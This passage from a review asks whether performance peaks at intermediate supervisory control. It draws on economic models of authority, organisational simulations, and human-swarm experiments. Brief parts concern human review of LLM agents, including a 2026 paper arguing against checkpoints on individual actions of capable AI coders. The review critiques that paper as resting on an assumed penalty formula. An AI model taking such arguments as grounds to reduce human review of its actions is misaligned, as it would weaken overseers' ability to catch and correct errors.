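where *S* is the set of reviewed stages, *L*(*S*) is the loss from work that departs from what the person wanted, and *c*(*s*) is the effort of a review at stage *s*. Another review is worth having only if it reduces *L* by more than it costs. The choice of stages matters as well as their number, so two schedules with the same amount of review can have different results.

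Agents of nearly equal ability may also need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. The second system may have needed less because it was better at identifying its own doubtful cases, which would have the same effect as a better risk score in Turan's simulation.

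### Lost initiative

Control may also change how hard the agents work. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model a supervisor and a subordinate who must choose one project from several that look identical at first. At least one project is so bad that neither of them would pick at random. Each can therefore put effort into learning what the projects are worth. The supervisor succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, and a higher probability requires more effort.

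The supervisor's favourite project earns her a profit *B*, and the subordinate's favourite project gives him a private benefit *b*, such as experience that helps his career. Their interests partly overlap, so on average his favourite earns her α*B* and hers gives him β*b*, where α and β are at most 1.

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A supervisor who has formal authority but hasn't learned anything about the projects will accept whatever an informed subordinate proposes, which leaves him with the real authority. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite and ignores his. Their payoffs are

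supervisor: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − her cost of effort,

subordinate: *E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − his cost of effort.

The subordinate's information matters only when the supervisor has none, which happens with probability 1 − *E*. He therefore raises his effort until its marginal cost equals (1 − *E*)*b*, so he makes less effort when she is more likely to be informed.

If the supervisor delegates the decision, she can't overrule him. Her information then matters only when he has found nothing, and his marginal gain from effort rises to (1 − β*E*)*b*. Since β is usually below 1, he works harder. But he now picks his own favourite project even when she knows of one that would earn her more.

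Profit can follow an upright U, rather than an inverted one, as the supervisor learns more. Suppose the subordinate's effort costs him *be*²/2, which makes his best choice *e* = 1 − *E* when she has authority, and let α = 0.8. Profit before the supervisor's own costs is then *B* times *E* + 0.8(1 − *E*)². That gives 0.80*B* if she never learns anything, 0.69*B* if she is informed 40% of the time, and *B* if she always is. Profit is lowest in the middle because a moderately informed supervisor discourages the subordinate's effort without knowing enough to make up for it.

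A peak does appear if influence means the chance that the supervisor is allowed to overrule. Let that chance be *p*, and suppose that the subordinate learns whether she has the right only after he has done his research. Aghion and Tirole mention random allocations of authority only in passing, but their payoffs are enough to work out an example. Keep α = 0.8 and the same cost of effort, set β = 0.2, and hold the supervisor's chance of being informed at 0.7. The subordinate's best effort is *e* = 0.86 − 0.56*p*, and profit before her own costs is

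*B* × [0.7 + *e*(0.1 + 0.14*p*)].

Profit is 0.786*B* if she can never overrule him, peaks at 0.799*B* when *p* = 0.41, and falls to 0.772*B* if she can always overrule him. The peak is very flat, since the best arrangement earns less than 4% more than the worst.

Its position is much more sensitive. The next table changes only the supervisor's chance of being informed.

| Chance that the supervisor is informed | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
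|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best chance of being able to overrule | 0 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

The supervisor should keep most of her authority if she knows the projects well and give it all up if she is informed half the time. The best *p* depends just as much on the subordinate's interests. When the supervisor is informed 70% of the time, the best *p* is 0.77 at α = 0.7, 0.41 at α = 0.8, and 0 at α = 0.9.

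These results fit the more general conditions under which Aghion and Tirole find delegation worthwhile. They predict that supervisors will delegate decisions that matter little to them and a lot to the subordinate, decisions on which they can trust the subordinate, and decisions on new matters in which they have little experience. They expect supervisors to keep decisions about activities they know well. A subordinate's trust in the supervisor, meaning a high β, also favours keeping control, because the subordinate then doesn't work much harder when the supervisor delegates. Aghion and Tirole find these predictions consistent with business history and casual observation, but say that conclusive evidence would need more thorough studies.

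They also describe an arrangement between full control and delegation, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the supervisor can reverse his decisions, but doing so lowers her payoff. If it lowers her payoff enough, she will reverse him only when the stakes are high. This supervisor is on the loop. The subordinate's initiative and the supervisor's loss of control both fall between their levels under full control and under delegation.

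Overload helps in this model, whereas in Turan's simulation it lets dangerous actions through. A supervisor with many subordinates has less time to learn about each one's projects, so each expects to be overruled less often and works harder. Aghion and Tirole show that a firm should always take on enough subordinates that adding one more would lose money if nobody's effort changed. They point out that the supervisor would do better to promise to spend her time on leisure, but nobody would believe her.

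Their model assumes that the subordinates' tasks are independent, but departments or robots often have to coordinate with one another, which is a common reason for central control. Still, Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek found that decentralisation can be best even when coordination is very important, as summarised in Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008).

### Assumptions that remove the peak

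In the blended-judgement model, the peak disappears if the supervisor shares too many of the agents' mistakes, for instance because both rely on the same faulty map. Suppose again that errors average zero in a large group and that the supervisor's are typically half as large as the agents'. Partial control is then best only if the correlation between the two sets of errors is below 0.5. Above that, full supervisor control is best.

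The inverted U can also disappear when the supervisor controls each agent separately. With the two robots that veer by 3 degrees and 1 degree, the supervisor could take over the first completely and leave the second alone. Both would then be 1 degree off, and performance would be −2 instead of −8. A level of 0.5 was best only because the supervisor had to apply the same level to both robots. The inverted U also depends on the squared loss. The two robots' errors add up to 4 degrees at every common level of control, so the curve would be flat if performance fell in proportion to the size of each error.

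In the limited-attention model, performance no longer falls at high levels of control if the reviewer doesn't tire. When Turan ignored fatigue and treated missing an action that should have been blocked as fifty times as bad as a needless escalation, the best policy was to escalate almost everything.

The fall also occurs only if the risk scores carry some information. In the simplified calculation with a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches about 52 dangerous actions when a perfect scorer sends 83 actions for review, compared with about 40 when all 125 are sent. If the 83 actions are chosen at random, the reviewer catches only about 35. When the scores carry no information, more escalation is always better, however tired the reviewer gets, because holding actions back removes dangerous and harmless ones in the same proportion.

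In the lost-initiative model, profit peaks at an intermediate level of control only if the subordinate's effort (*e*) responds to the chance of being overruled. A robot with a fixed search routine gathers the same information whether or not it might be overruled. Because *e* is then constant, profit can only rise with the supervisor's right to overrule, and she should keep that right in full. If effort does respond but the two parties' interests are identical (α = 1), overruling gains the supervisor nothing and discourages the subordinate, so she should give up the right.

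The best share of decisions for her to keep also depends on when the subordinate learns which ones are his. If he knows before he starts, he works hard on his own decisions and little on hers. Total profit then changes linearly with the share she keeps, so it is best for her to keep either all of the decisions or none. In the example with *E* = 0.7, she should delegate everything.

Aghion and Tirole limit their argument to work in which nobody knows the right action in advance. If both parties already know what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax fraud, closer checking makes the subordinate behave better, and the supervisor has no reason to check less to preserve initiative.

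## Simulations that vary the supervisor's influence

In a simulation, researchers give each agent rules to follow, let the agents interact and record how the group performs. They can then rerun the same group with more or less supervision, which is rarely possible with a real company or army unit. Few researchers have compared several levels of supervision this way, and the quantity they vary differs greatly from study to study.

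### Steering a group through its culture

Computer scientists at Southern Illinois University proposed the "man on the loop" role in *Natural human role in supervising complex control systems*. The role was meant to let one person guide large collections of agents with competing objectives without being overwhelmed. To do this, they modelled the agents' psychology, social ties and culture. They tested the idea in a domain-independent simulation and compared the results with natural systems. The paper's abstract doesn't mention levels of influence, a performance curve or the Yerkes–Dodson law, so it supports the idea of the role but not an inverted U.

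In an undated summary, *MOTL Control Paradigm*, co-author Gaurav Tuli says the experiments compared three scenarios: nobody intervened, the supervisor gave individual commands, or the supervisor changed policies that applied to every agent. Tuli reports that policy changes measurably altered the group's behaviour and that supervisors could manage large systems this way without being overloaded, but he gives no figures. Even with figures, the three scenarios wouldn't form a curve, because direct and indirect control don't lie on a single scale.

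Tuli and Hexmoor (2010) came closer to a continuous scale in *Influencing Agent Group Behavior by Adjusting Cultural Trait Values*, which simulated a team of agents crossing hostile territory on a reconnaissance mission. A user adjusts two traits that the whole team shares, uncertainty avoidance (how strongly the agents shun unclear situations) and individualism (how far they put their own interests before the group's). Once users had learned how the traits affected results for the team and its members, they could produce the results they wanted. Tuli's summary of this study, *Man On The Loop (MOTL) ISR Supervision*, describes the traits as sliders on a screen and says that small adjustments significantly changed the mission's outcome.

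Moving such a slider from low to high individualism changes the team's character but doesn't give the supervisor more control over it. If a middling value worked best, that would show how individualistic a reconnaissance team should be. To test the inverted-U claim, researchers would have to vary how often, or how far, the user may move the sliders. The best setting would probably also differ between missions, since Tuli and Hexmoor say that the traits have no meaning outside their context and that timing matters.

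Hexmoor's *Oversight of Reorganization in Massive Multiagent Systems* applies the same approach to a simulated football match between Italy and Brazil. Before kick-off, the user chooses attack, defend or self-gain as the norm for each team. The user can also switch on or off the software that lets players change roles. Roles limit what players do, so a poor assignment wastes a player's ability. For example, a player who can run at speed 6 runs at only 4 if his role calls for 4.

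Hexmoor points out that standard methods can calculate the value of each combination of norm and line-up. The user would then know which ways of organising the team to aim for, but not how much to intervene during the match.

### How tightly rules should bind

The clearest peak comes from management research. In *Optimal Structure, Market Dynamism, and the Strategy of Simple Rules*, Davis, Eisenhardt and Bingham (2009) simulated a company with ten levels of structure, which set how tightly its rules bind its employees. They define structure as constraint on action, which makes it a form of indirect control. Yahoo!, for example, had rules for alliances with other companies that kept its basic service free and ruled out exclusive deals, so a manager didn't have to step in to steer each negotiation.

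In the simulation, business opportunities arrive at random. Each has ten features, each either 0 or 1. The company responds with ten actions. A rule fixes some of them, and the company improvises each of the others by tossing a coin. If enough of the ten actions match the opportunity's features, the company captures the opportunity and earns its payoff. The amount of structure is the number of fixed actions, from 1 to 10. Every action uses some of the company's limited attention, and an improvised action uses more than a fixed one.

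Davis and colleagues ran the simulation 50 times at each level. Average performance peaked at three fixed actions. It fell steeply with fewer than three and more gradually with more, so a company that doesn't know its best level should err towards too many constraints. Because of this asymmetry, they say that the relation isn't an inverted U, though it still is one in the sense of a rise followed by a fall.

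The peak results from two opposing effects. Fixed actions save attention, so the company can pursue more opportunities in the same time, but they also narrow the range it can capture. A company that improvises every action has some chance of capturing any opportunity, but with a rule that fixes all ten actions, it can capture only the opportunities that the rule fits.

Davis and colleagues separated four kinds of market change and found that only one of them changed how much structure worked best. Management researchers had generally expected companies in fast-changing markets to need less structure.

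| Change in the market | Effect on the curve | Best amount of structure |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities arrive faster | Higher at every level | Same |
| More features must match | Lower | Same |
| The company misreads more features | Lower and flatter around the peak | Same, but more levels do about equally well |
| Opportunities follow less of a pattern | Narrow peak instead of a broad plateau | Less |

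Structure makes the simulated company's actions more accurate only when the market has a pattern. The company fixes its actions as 1s and 0s in the same proportions as they occur in the market. If 80% of the features are 1s, a fixed action matches with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. If 1s and 0s are equally common, a fixed action also matches only half the time, so structure still saves attention but doesn't improve accuracy. These cases correspond to the low and high levels of unpredictability that Davis and colleagues compared.

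The width of the peak matters to a manager as much as its position. In the predictable market, many amounts of structure worked about equally well, so there was little to gain from finding the best one, but in the unpredictable market a small departure from the best amount lowered performance considerably.

The finding that the other three changes left the peak in place is less certain. The amount of structure can change only in whole steps, so a shift of less than one fixed action could have gone unnoticed. Davis and colleagues therefore say that the best level stayed the same "within the precision of this simulation experiment".

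They also measure structure by counting fixed actions, and put less weight on how the parts of an organisation fit together. Rivkin and Siggelkow's *Balancing Search and Stability* (2003) examines how elements of a firm's design depend on one another. Their simulated firm has a hierarchy that reviews subordinates' proposals, and incentives that reward subordinates for the results of their department or of the whole firm. If these elements depend on one another, a firm can't choose the best amount of review without considering its incentives. When it changes how it pays the heads of its departments, it may also have to change how closely their superiors check them. The peak of the inverted U could then move even if the market stayed the same.

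### Managers whose advice workers can reject

In the simulation by Davis and colleagues, a rule is fully binding wherever it applies. *An Agent-Based Model of Hierarchical Information-Sharing Organizations in Asynchronous Environments* (Rhodes, Crabtree and Freeman, 2024) studies a weaker kind of influence, in which managers advise and workers decide. Workers see local conditions, while managers see the bigger picture. When conditions change at different times in different places, these views can conflict without anyone having made a mistake, because a manager's view can be right for the organisation as a whole but wrong for the place where one worker is.

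Rhodes and colleagues conclude that the best strategy is for managers to keep giving input while workers retain some autonomy. The Santa Fe Institute's *Research brief* (2024) on the study reports that teams with a hierarchy did better than teams without one in most scenarios, provided that workers could judge the manager's input for themselves. This suggests that an intermediate level of authority works best, since some input usually beats none and unquestioning obedience does worse than judgement, but "some autonomy" is too vague to locate that level.

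The simulation also leaves out much of what gives real managers their influence. According to the description of its code, *Hierarchical information-sharing organizations in asynchronous environments 1.2.0*, agents can't punish one another and nobody has social power, so a worker can reject bad advice at no risk. In a real company, a worker might follow bad advice to avoid trouble, which could give a manager who meant only to advise more control than is good for the group.

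### One, four or nine supervisors

*Context-Based Concurrent Experience Sharing in Multiagent Systems* (Garant, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) shows how much the choice of axis can matter. It simulates a network of 100 learning agents arranged in a grid. Tasks arrive from outside, and each agent either works on a task or passes it to a neighbour. Each agent sees only its own surroundings and learns by trial and error which choice gets tasks finished sooner.

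The supervisors in this network are programs. At regular intervals, they collect each agent's record of what it did and what happened next, work out which agents face similar conditions, and share the experience among those agents. They don't give orders. Garant and colleagues compared networks with zero, one, four and nine supervisors and ran each version 110 times, with tasks entering at the centre or the edge and at eleven different rates. They scored each run by adding up how far the average time per task exceeded the best time ever reached, so a lower score means faster learning.

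| Supervisors | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents under each supervisor | – | 99 | 24 | about 10 |
| Delay while learning (no supervisor = 100) | 100 | about 50 | in between | less than 75 |

Performance follows an inverted U when plotted against the number of supervisors, and it peaks at one supervisor. The same results improve steadily when plotted against the number of agents under each supervisor, from no supervision to 10, 24 and 99 agents.

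The second axis is the better measure of influence here. Supervisors share experience only within their own group, so each has less to pass on when the network is split among nine of them. Results from larger networks support this reading. When Garant and colleagues kept nine supervisors but increased the network from 100 to 729 agents, the advantage over having no supervisor grew from roughly 30% to 40%. The network therefore provides no evidence that too much influence hurts.

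Varying the intervention rate didn't produce a peak either. Garant and colleagues tried eight intervals between reports, and the agents learned more slowly as the intervals got longer. Conditions changed between reports, so a supervisor with old records could match agents that no longer had much in common.

An interior optimum could return if the communication that supervision requires is counted against it. A single supervisor needs nine times as much communication as nine supervisors do, and Garant and colleagues consider a single supervisor infeasible in many real systems. They suggest that more distributed supervision tends to do better once communication is taken into account. The peak would then be in net value rather than in speed of learning.

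The benefit also depends on how well informed the supervisors are. Garant and colleagues added noise to the data that supervisors used to match agents. When the noise drowned out the signal, sharing could halve or double the delay, even though the supervisors never gave orders. On average, sharing made no difference.

### Peaks that emerge and peaks that researchers assume

Some simulated peaks are less informative than others because they come from a formula that the researchers put in themselves. *The Intervention Penalty* (2026) simulates human checkpoints in AI coding, where an agent has to stop so that a person can check its work. The paper hypothesises that frequent intervention harms an AI agent's performance much as micromanagement harms an employee's, and its simulation uses a formula for this penalty. It finds that the frequency of intervention may predict worse results more strongly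 than the remaining differences in the agents' ability do, and it argues against supervising individual actions when the AI is capable enough.

A result like this can depend on the size of the penalty the programmer chooses, as an invented example shows. Suppose a program gives an agent 80 points for a coding task, subtracts two points for every checkpoint, and adds or subtracts some points for ability. If the number of checkpoints varies evenly from 0 to 10, the checkpoints alone give the scores a standard deviation of 6.3 points. If ability contributes a standard deviation of 3 points, the number of checkpoints predicts the score better than ability does. With a penalty of half a point per checkpoint, the 6.3 falls to 1.6 and ability becomes the stronger predictor.

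The scores in this example fall steadily as checkpoints increase. The programmer could turn the decline into an inverted U by adding a benefit that shrinks with each checkpoint, and could put the peak anywhere by adjusting the two numbers. Turan's peak has the same weakness because it came from an assumed fatigue formula.

A peak is more informative if the programmers didn't build it in. In the simulation by Davis and colleagues, a company's score falls when it has more than three fixed actions because rigid rules fit fewer of the opportunities that happen to arrive, not because the program penalizes extra rules directly. Davis and colleagues did assume that improvising takes more attention than following a rule, which gives structure an advantage from the start. But they found the same general pattern when they tried several values for the difference, which is a good test of whether a peak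 depends on one convenient number. They also hadn't expected the curve to be lopsided.

They also wrote a formula to help interpret the simulation, and it is much closer to an assumed peak. If *x* is the amount of structure and *u* is unpredictability, performance is

*P*(*x*, *u*) = ln(*ux*) / (*ux*).

The logarithm represents efficiency, which grows more slowly as structure increases, and dividing by *x* represents the loss of flexibility. Performance peaks at *x* = *e*/*u*, where *e* is about 2.72, so halving unpredictability doubles the best amount of structure. With *u* = 1, performance is 0 at one fixed action, 0.37 at three and 0.23 at ten. This pattern resembles the lopsided curve in the simulation.

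This resemblance adds little evidence. Davis and colleagues had also tried linear functions, which didn't reproduce the simulation's results, and they describe the formula as an aid to interpretation. The formula also implies that unpredictability does no harm to a company that adjusts its structure, because the height of its peak is 1/*e* whatever the value of *u*. Davis and colleagues conclude instead that companies in unpredictable markets capture fewer opportunities even at the best level of structure.

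Their simulation shows that limited attention and varied opportunities are enough to produce a peak. Too much control hurts the simulated company even though it has no tired reviewers or resentful subordinates. A real group with the same two features might therefore also have a peak, unless something else offsets the effect.

A real manager can't use the simulation to find that peak. Three fixed actions out of ten is the best level for a simulated company whose opportunities have exactly ten features, but nobody knows how to count the features of a real alliance or rescue mission. To predict the best level for an actual group, researchers would have to measure how much attention an improvised decision takes and how closely one task resembles the next. They would then have to test the prediction by giving similar groups different amounts of structure. Davis and colleagues describe the existing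 evidence from real organisations as modest, since it consists mainly of case comparisons and of quadratic tests that can't distinguish an inverted U from a plateau.

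## Experiments with people steering robot swarms

Robot swarms are a hard test of human supervision because commands can disrupt the interactions that make a swarm useful. In a flock, for example, each robot steers in the average direction of its neighbours. If an operator orders a quarter of the robots to turn, the rest may follow or the flock may split in two. Walker (2017), in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, explains that operators usually can't command each robot individually or specify the swarm's overall behaviour directly, so they have to shape that behaviour by influencing how the robots interact.

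Too much control is less likely to harm robots that work independently than robots in a swarm. Researchers usually assume that an independent robot does worse the longer its operator neglects it, so extra attention takes time but does no harm in itself. If too much control hurts any kind of group, it should hurt a swarm, so a failure to find harm in swarms would count heavily against the inverted-U claim. The experiments below used human operators and simulated swarms.

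### Foraging with and without an operator

In *Human-Swarm Interaction*, Kolling, Sycara and colleagues (2013) asked 32 people to use swarms of 50 to 200 robots to collect information. About 75 targets appeared at random places in each five-minute mission, and each lost value while no robot was close enough to collect from it. The robots had to stay in radio contact with a base. Some participants drew a box around a group of robots and ordered the group to, for example, "stop", "come here" or "spread out". Others placed beacons that applied the same kinds of order to any robot within range.

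All the robots began by moving at random, so a participant who did nothing would have got the same results as the simplest of five programs that Kolling and colleagues ran for comparison. The table shows the average share of the available information that 100 robots collected.

| Map | Idle operator (random movement) | Operator selects robots | Operator places beacons | Best of the five programs |
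|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 64% | 49% | 38% | 75% |
| Two rooms | 44% | 38% | 33% | 53% |
| Scattered obstacles | 34% | 36% | 31% | 60% |
| Rooms and corridors | 29% | 35% | 30% | 42% |
| Obstacles and rooms, no map given | 35% | 37% | 34% | 61% |

On the open map, participants did worse than the swarm did when left alone. Obstacles hurt participants' results less than those of the uncontrolled swarm, and on the three hardest maps the two did about equally well, with no significant difference.

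Participants who selected robots beat a program in which robots move at random but approach any target they sense. On the maps with obstacles, they won by only 719 points to 695. Two other programs, in which the robots push away from one another and so spread out, beat the participants on every map. These results are weaker than the usual summary of this experiment, such as the one in *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, which describes selecting robots as the best method in complex environments.

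Whether human steering helped therefore depended on the terrain and on the program it was compared with. Steering did worse than random movement on open ground and may have done slightly better among rooms and corridors, but it had no advantage over the better programs anywhere. A person might still have improved on those programs by supervising them, but Kolling and colleagues didn't test that combination. They also point out that they wrote the programs for this one task, whereas a real mission can change in ways no programmer expected.

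Some of the harm came from inexperience. One of the two people who had helped to build the system collected 72% of the information on the open map by selecting robots, more than the idle swarm's average of 64%. Participants' scores also fell as the swarm grew from 50 robots to 200, by about 120 points with selection and 220 with beacons. The programs did equally well at both sizes, after Kolling and colleagues had adjusted each robot's abilities to keep the swarms comparable.

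Participants who selected robots gave an average of 56 orders per mission, about one every five seconds, and those who gave more orders tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.41, just short of significance). With 200 robots, the correlation was 0.79. Among participants who used beacons, those whose orders reached more robots at a time scored lower (a correlation of −0.45). The relationship between influence and performance therefore depended on whether influence was measured by the frequency of orders or the number of robots affected. These correlations don't establish a cause, since skilled operators may give more orders and aim them better.

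Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2013) come closer to reporting an inverted U in *Levels of Automation for Human Influence of Robot Swarms*. Their robots searched for targets either by dispersing on their own or by going to destinations that the operator set. On maps with many obstacles and narrow passages, the swarm needed some human influence, but beyond a certain point more influence made it perform worse. Kolling and colleagues add in their survey of the field that operators could switch between the two modes and did best with a mixture.

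However, operators chose how much to intervene, so trouble may have caused both the extra influence and the poor results. To rule this out, Walker and colleagues would have had to fix the share of time in each mode beforehand.

### Neglect benevolence

Robots can follow orders such as "stop" and "come here" without having to agree on anything. A flock that must settle on a common direction is easier to disrupt, and researchers first looked for neglect benevolence in such a flock. A swarm shows neglect benevolence when it does better if the supervisor waits before giving the next command.

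Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, gave 21 people a flock of 40 robots and an open field, 100 metres square, that contained 40 hidden targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at the same time, so a scattered flock found little. Each change of direction took time to work:

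1. The operator sends a heading. Every robot misreads it by a random amount, so the robots set off in different directions.
2. Every two seconds, each robot changes its heading to the average of its own and its neighbours'.
3. After enough rounds of averaging, robots that are still connected move in the same direction.
4. The operator can switch on spacing rules, which draw distant neighbours together and push close ones apart.

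A new heading introduces new errors and restarts the process. Robots can sense neighbours only within four metres, so the flock breaks up if they drift too far apart before they agree.

Walker and colleagues varied the communication delay rather than the number of commands. With a delay of ten seconds in each direction, operators had to wait 20 seconds to see a command take effect. In a third condition, they kept the delay but showed operators where the robots would probably be by then. Connectivity in the table is zero if the flock has split and rises as the robots become better linked.

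| Average per mission | No delay | Delay | Delay with predicted positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

The delay made operators give fewer commands, and the flock held together better, as neglect benevolence predicts. But the operators also found fewer targets. The survey by Kolling and colleagues cites this experiment as evidence against frequent commands, even though operators found the most targets in the condition where they gave the most commands.

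The delay itself makes steering harder, so the lower score isn't evidence that giving fewer commands hurt performance. The condition with predicted positions better separates the effect of the delay from the effect of giving fewer commands. In that condition, operators gave about a third fewer commands than they did without a delay and found nearly as many targets, a difference that wasn't significant. Apparently they could give fewer commands with little loss in performance, but they didn't perform better by doing so.

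Operators also differed in how often they applied the spacing rules. Frequent use kept the flock better connected, but it strayed further from the intended direction. Operators who rarely used the rules let the robots reach agreement on more of their headings, but their flocks swept less ground. Both groups found about the same number of targets, so Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) call the two strategies equally successful in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*.

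The theoretical case is firmer. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) considered a swarm moving towards one goal when the operator wants to redirect it to another. They proved that, for a class of linear systems, an immediate command sometimes gives a worse result than a later one, and they devised an algorithm to calculate the best time. Their co-author Sycara (2016), in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, describes the class as all stable linear time-invariant systems. Such systems settle down by themselves, respond in proportion to how far they are from their goal, and follow rules that stay the same over time.

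A single robot on a straight track is enough to illustrate the effect. Suppose that its speed in metres per second is always a tenth of its distance in metres from its goal, so that it slows down as it gets closer. It starts 10 metres east of the new goal, and the old goal lies 10 metres west of the new one. The robot is therefore already going the right way. It is also going faster than it would after a new command, because it is 20 metres from the old goal and only 10 from the new one. After *t* seconds without a command, its position in metres east of the new goal is

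20*e*^(−*t*/10) − 10.

This is zero after 6.9 seconds, so a command the operator sends at about that time reaches the robot as it passes the new goal.

| Seconds before the command | 0 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total seconds until the robot settles within 10 cm of the new goal | 46 | 36 | 7 | 43 | 63 |

Operators perform best when they wait before sending the command, but for less than 20 seconds. This is because sending it at once makes the robot slow down early, which takes 39 seconds longer than necessary, while an operator who waits 20 seconds has to bring the robot back.

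However, the proof offers limited support for the inverted-U claim. If the old goal had been further east, every second of waiting would have taken the robot away from the new goal, and an immediate command would have been best. The theorem proves only that waiting is sometimes better. The operator also sends exactly one command in every column of the table, so the peak shows the best time to send a command, not the best amount of control. This result would limit how often a supervisor should intervene only if each command needed time to take effect before the next.

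A badly timed command can waste time or keep some of a swarm's robots from reaching the goal. In one of Sycara's examples, an immediate command splits the swarm and only four robots reach the goal, whereas all of them reach it after a delayed command. In another example, in which the robots change formation, the best time for the command is 20.6 seconds after the start, and 10.0 seconds is too early.

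People who don't know a swarm's rules may be able to learn to find such moments. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) had participants watch a swarm move into one formation and decide when to send it into another. With practice, they came close to the best timing, and a display of the variables on which the robots were converging could improve their results. Someone who knows the rules can calculate the best moment beforehand, but no comparable method exists for finding the best overall amount of control. The task was also unusually predictable, with one command and a known goal.

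### The honeybee experiment

Ashcraft and colleagues sketched an inverted U and then compared several levels of influence, which few researchers have done. In their honeybee swarm, robots leave a hub to explore. A robot that finds a site judges its quality, then returns and "dances" to recruit others. When enough robots are assessing the same site, robots at the hub begin to "pipe", a signal that spreads among them. The swarm commits to the site once every robot at the hub is piping.

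The swarm chooses a site without any robot comparing all of them, and some layouts can lead it to choose badly. In one test, Ashcraft and colleagues placed poor sites between the hub and the better ones. Robots kept returning to report the poor sites, and the swarm's success rate in choosing the best site fell from 95% to 55%. A person who can see the whole map might notice this and send robots past the poor sites.

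Ashcraft and colleagues designed three difficult environments with patterns of this kind for the experiment with people. Each of the 36 participants supervised a swarm of 100 robots in three missions of up to 16 minutes, with the same level of influence throughout. The map on the screen was accurate in one mission. In another it omitted the best site and some others, and in the third it showed the wrong quality for most or all of the sites.

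Participants had three levels of influence: they could place eight beacons at once, one beacon, or one beacon with the adaptive limiter. The limiter gave them the least influence because it let only one to five robots at a time answer a call in any direction. The table shows how often the swarm chose the best site at each of these levels and at a fourth, where nobody intervened.

| Map on the screen | No operator | One beacon with limiter | One beacon (low influence) | Eight beacons (high influence) |
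|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 34% | 9 of 12 (75%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Best site missing | 34% | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4 of 12 (33%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Qualities wrong | 34% | 5 of 12 (42%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| All maps | 34% | 18 of 36 (50%) | 22 of 36 (61%) | 25 of 36 (69%) |

With an accurate map, success followed an inverted U, peaking when participants had one ordinary beacon. When the map omitted the best site, only participants with eight beacons did better than the unaided swarm. When the map gave the wrong site qualities, success rose with every increase in influence, as did the average across all three maps. These results support an optimum that depends on the quality of the supervisor's information much better than they support one fixed curve.

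Influence alone had no significant effect (*p* = 0.29), but its interaction with information did (*p* = 0.02). The fall on the accurate map is less certain (*p* = 0.07 in Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples).

Much of that fall came from the four swarms that never settled on a site. Of the other eight, six chose the best one. Ashcraft and colleagues saw operators place beacons over many sites, or repeatedly over one site, which kept the swarm from reaching the agreement it needs before it can move. They suggest letting the operator make the final choice. They think this would save a lot of time and hardly change which site is chosen. The fall on the accurate map might then shrink considerably, because it partly reflects how this swarm ends its search.

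Before recruiting participants, Ashcraft and colleagues tested two simulated operators. One was stubborn and kept placing beacons on whichever site looked best on the original map. With an accurate map, it succeeded in all 30 runs with eight beacons and in all 30 with one. So even in this swarm, high influence hurt performance only because of how people used it.

With faulty maps, the stubborn operator found the best site in none of 60 runs with eight beacons and in one of 60 with a single beacon, although the swarm alone succeeded about a third of the time. With the limiter, the operator succeeded in 18 of 60. The blended-judgement model would predict this, since a supervisor with worse judgement should have less control.

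Human participants showed the opposite pattern, benefiting most from high influence when their maps were wrong. Ashcraft and colleagues observed that people with eight beacons explored more and checked the information on their screens. Their extra influence also let them gather information, which was valuable when the map was faulty but mostly a distraction when it was accurate. A model that treats the supervisor's knowledge as fixed leaves out this benefit.

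Supervisors often don't know how good their information is, so an optimum that depends on it is hard to find. Suppose an operator must choose between one beacon and eight without knowing whether the map is accurate, and the two kinds of faulty map are equally likely. If we take the success rates in the table at face value, one beacon is the better choice only if the map has more than a 44% chance of being accurate. Eight beacons are therefore better if all three kinds of map are equally likely.

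The limiter was meant to spare operators this choice, and it helped the simulated ones. Unlike the stubborn simulated operator, the second one changed its target when the robots reported a better site. It succeeded in 57 of 90 runs with the limiter, compared with 38 with one ordinary beacon and 41 with eight. But the limiter was too restrictive for human operators. A swarm can get stuck between two sites of similar quality, and participants with the limiter couldn't call out enough robots to break the tie. Six of their 36 swarms never settled, compared with one of 36 for participants with an ordinary beacon.

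Other research on swarms supports the idea that the best level moves:

- **The operator's view.** In an experiment by Kapellmann, Salomons and Kolling (2016), in *Human-robot swarm interaction with limited situational awareness*, untrained operators barely affected how well a swarm gathered in one place. With a bird's-eye view, they gathered 90% of the robots.
- **The swarm's ability.** *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* describes a swarm that corrects for biases in its surroundings when it chooses a site. With an operator, it was 25% more accurate on hard decisions than a swarm without the correction, and it needed less human influence.
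- **The robots' sensors.** Kolling and colleagues describe two ways for an operator to steer through leader robots. The others can recognise the leaders and copy them, or they can treat them as ordinary neighbours, which weakens the operator's influence. Copying worked better overall, but the weaker influence worked better when the robots' sensors made large errors.

### Herding through a helper robot

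Some swarms have members that nobody can command. An airport, for example, can move a flock of birds only by frightening or attracting them. In the herding experiment that Yadav and colleagues published in November 2026, participants likewise could steer only a helper robot, not the animals. They penned about 20 of the 25 animals with simple commands and about 10 with a joystick.

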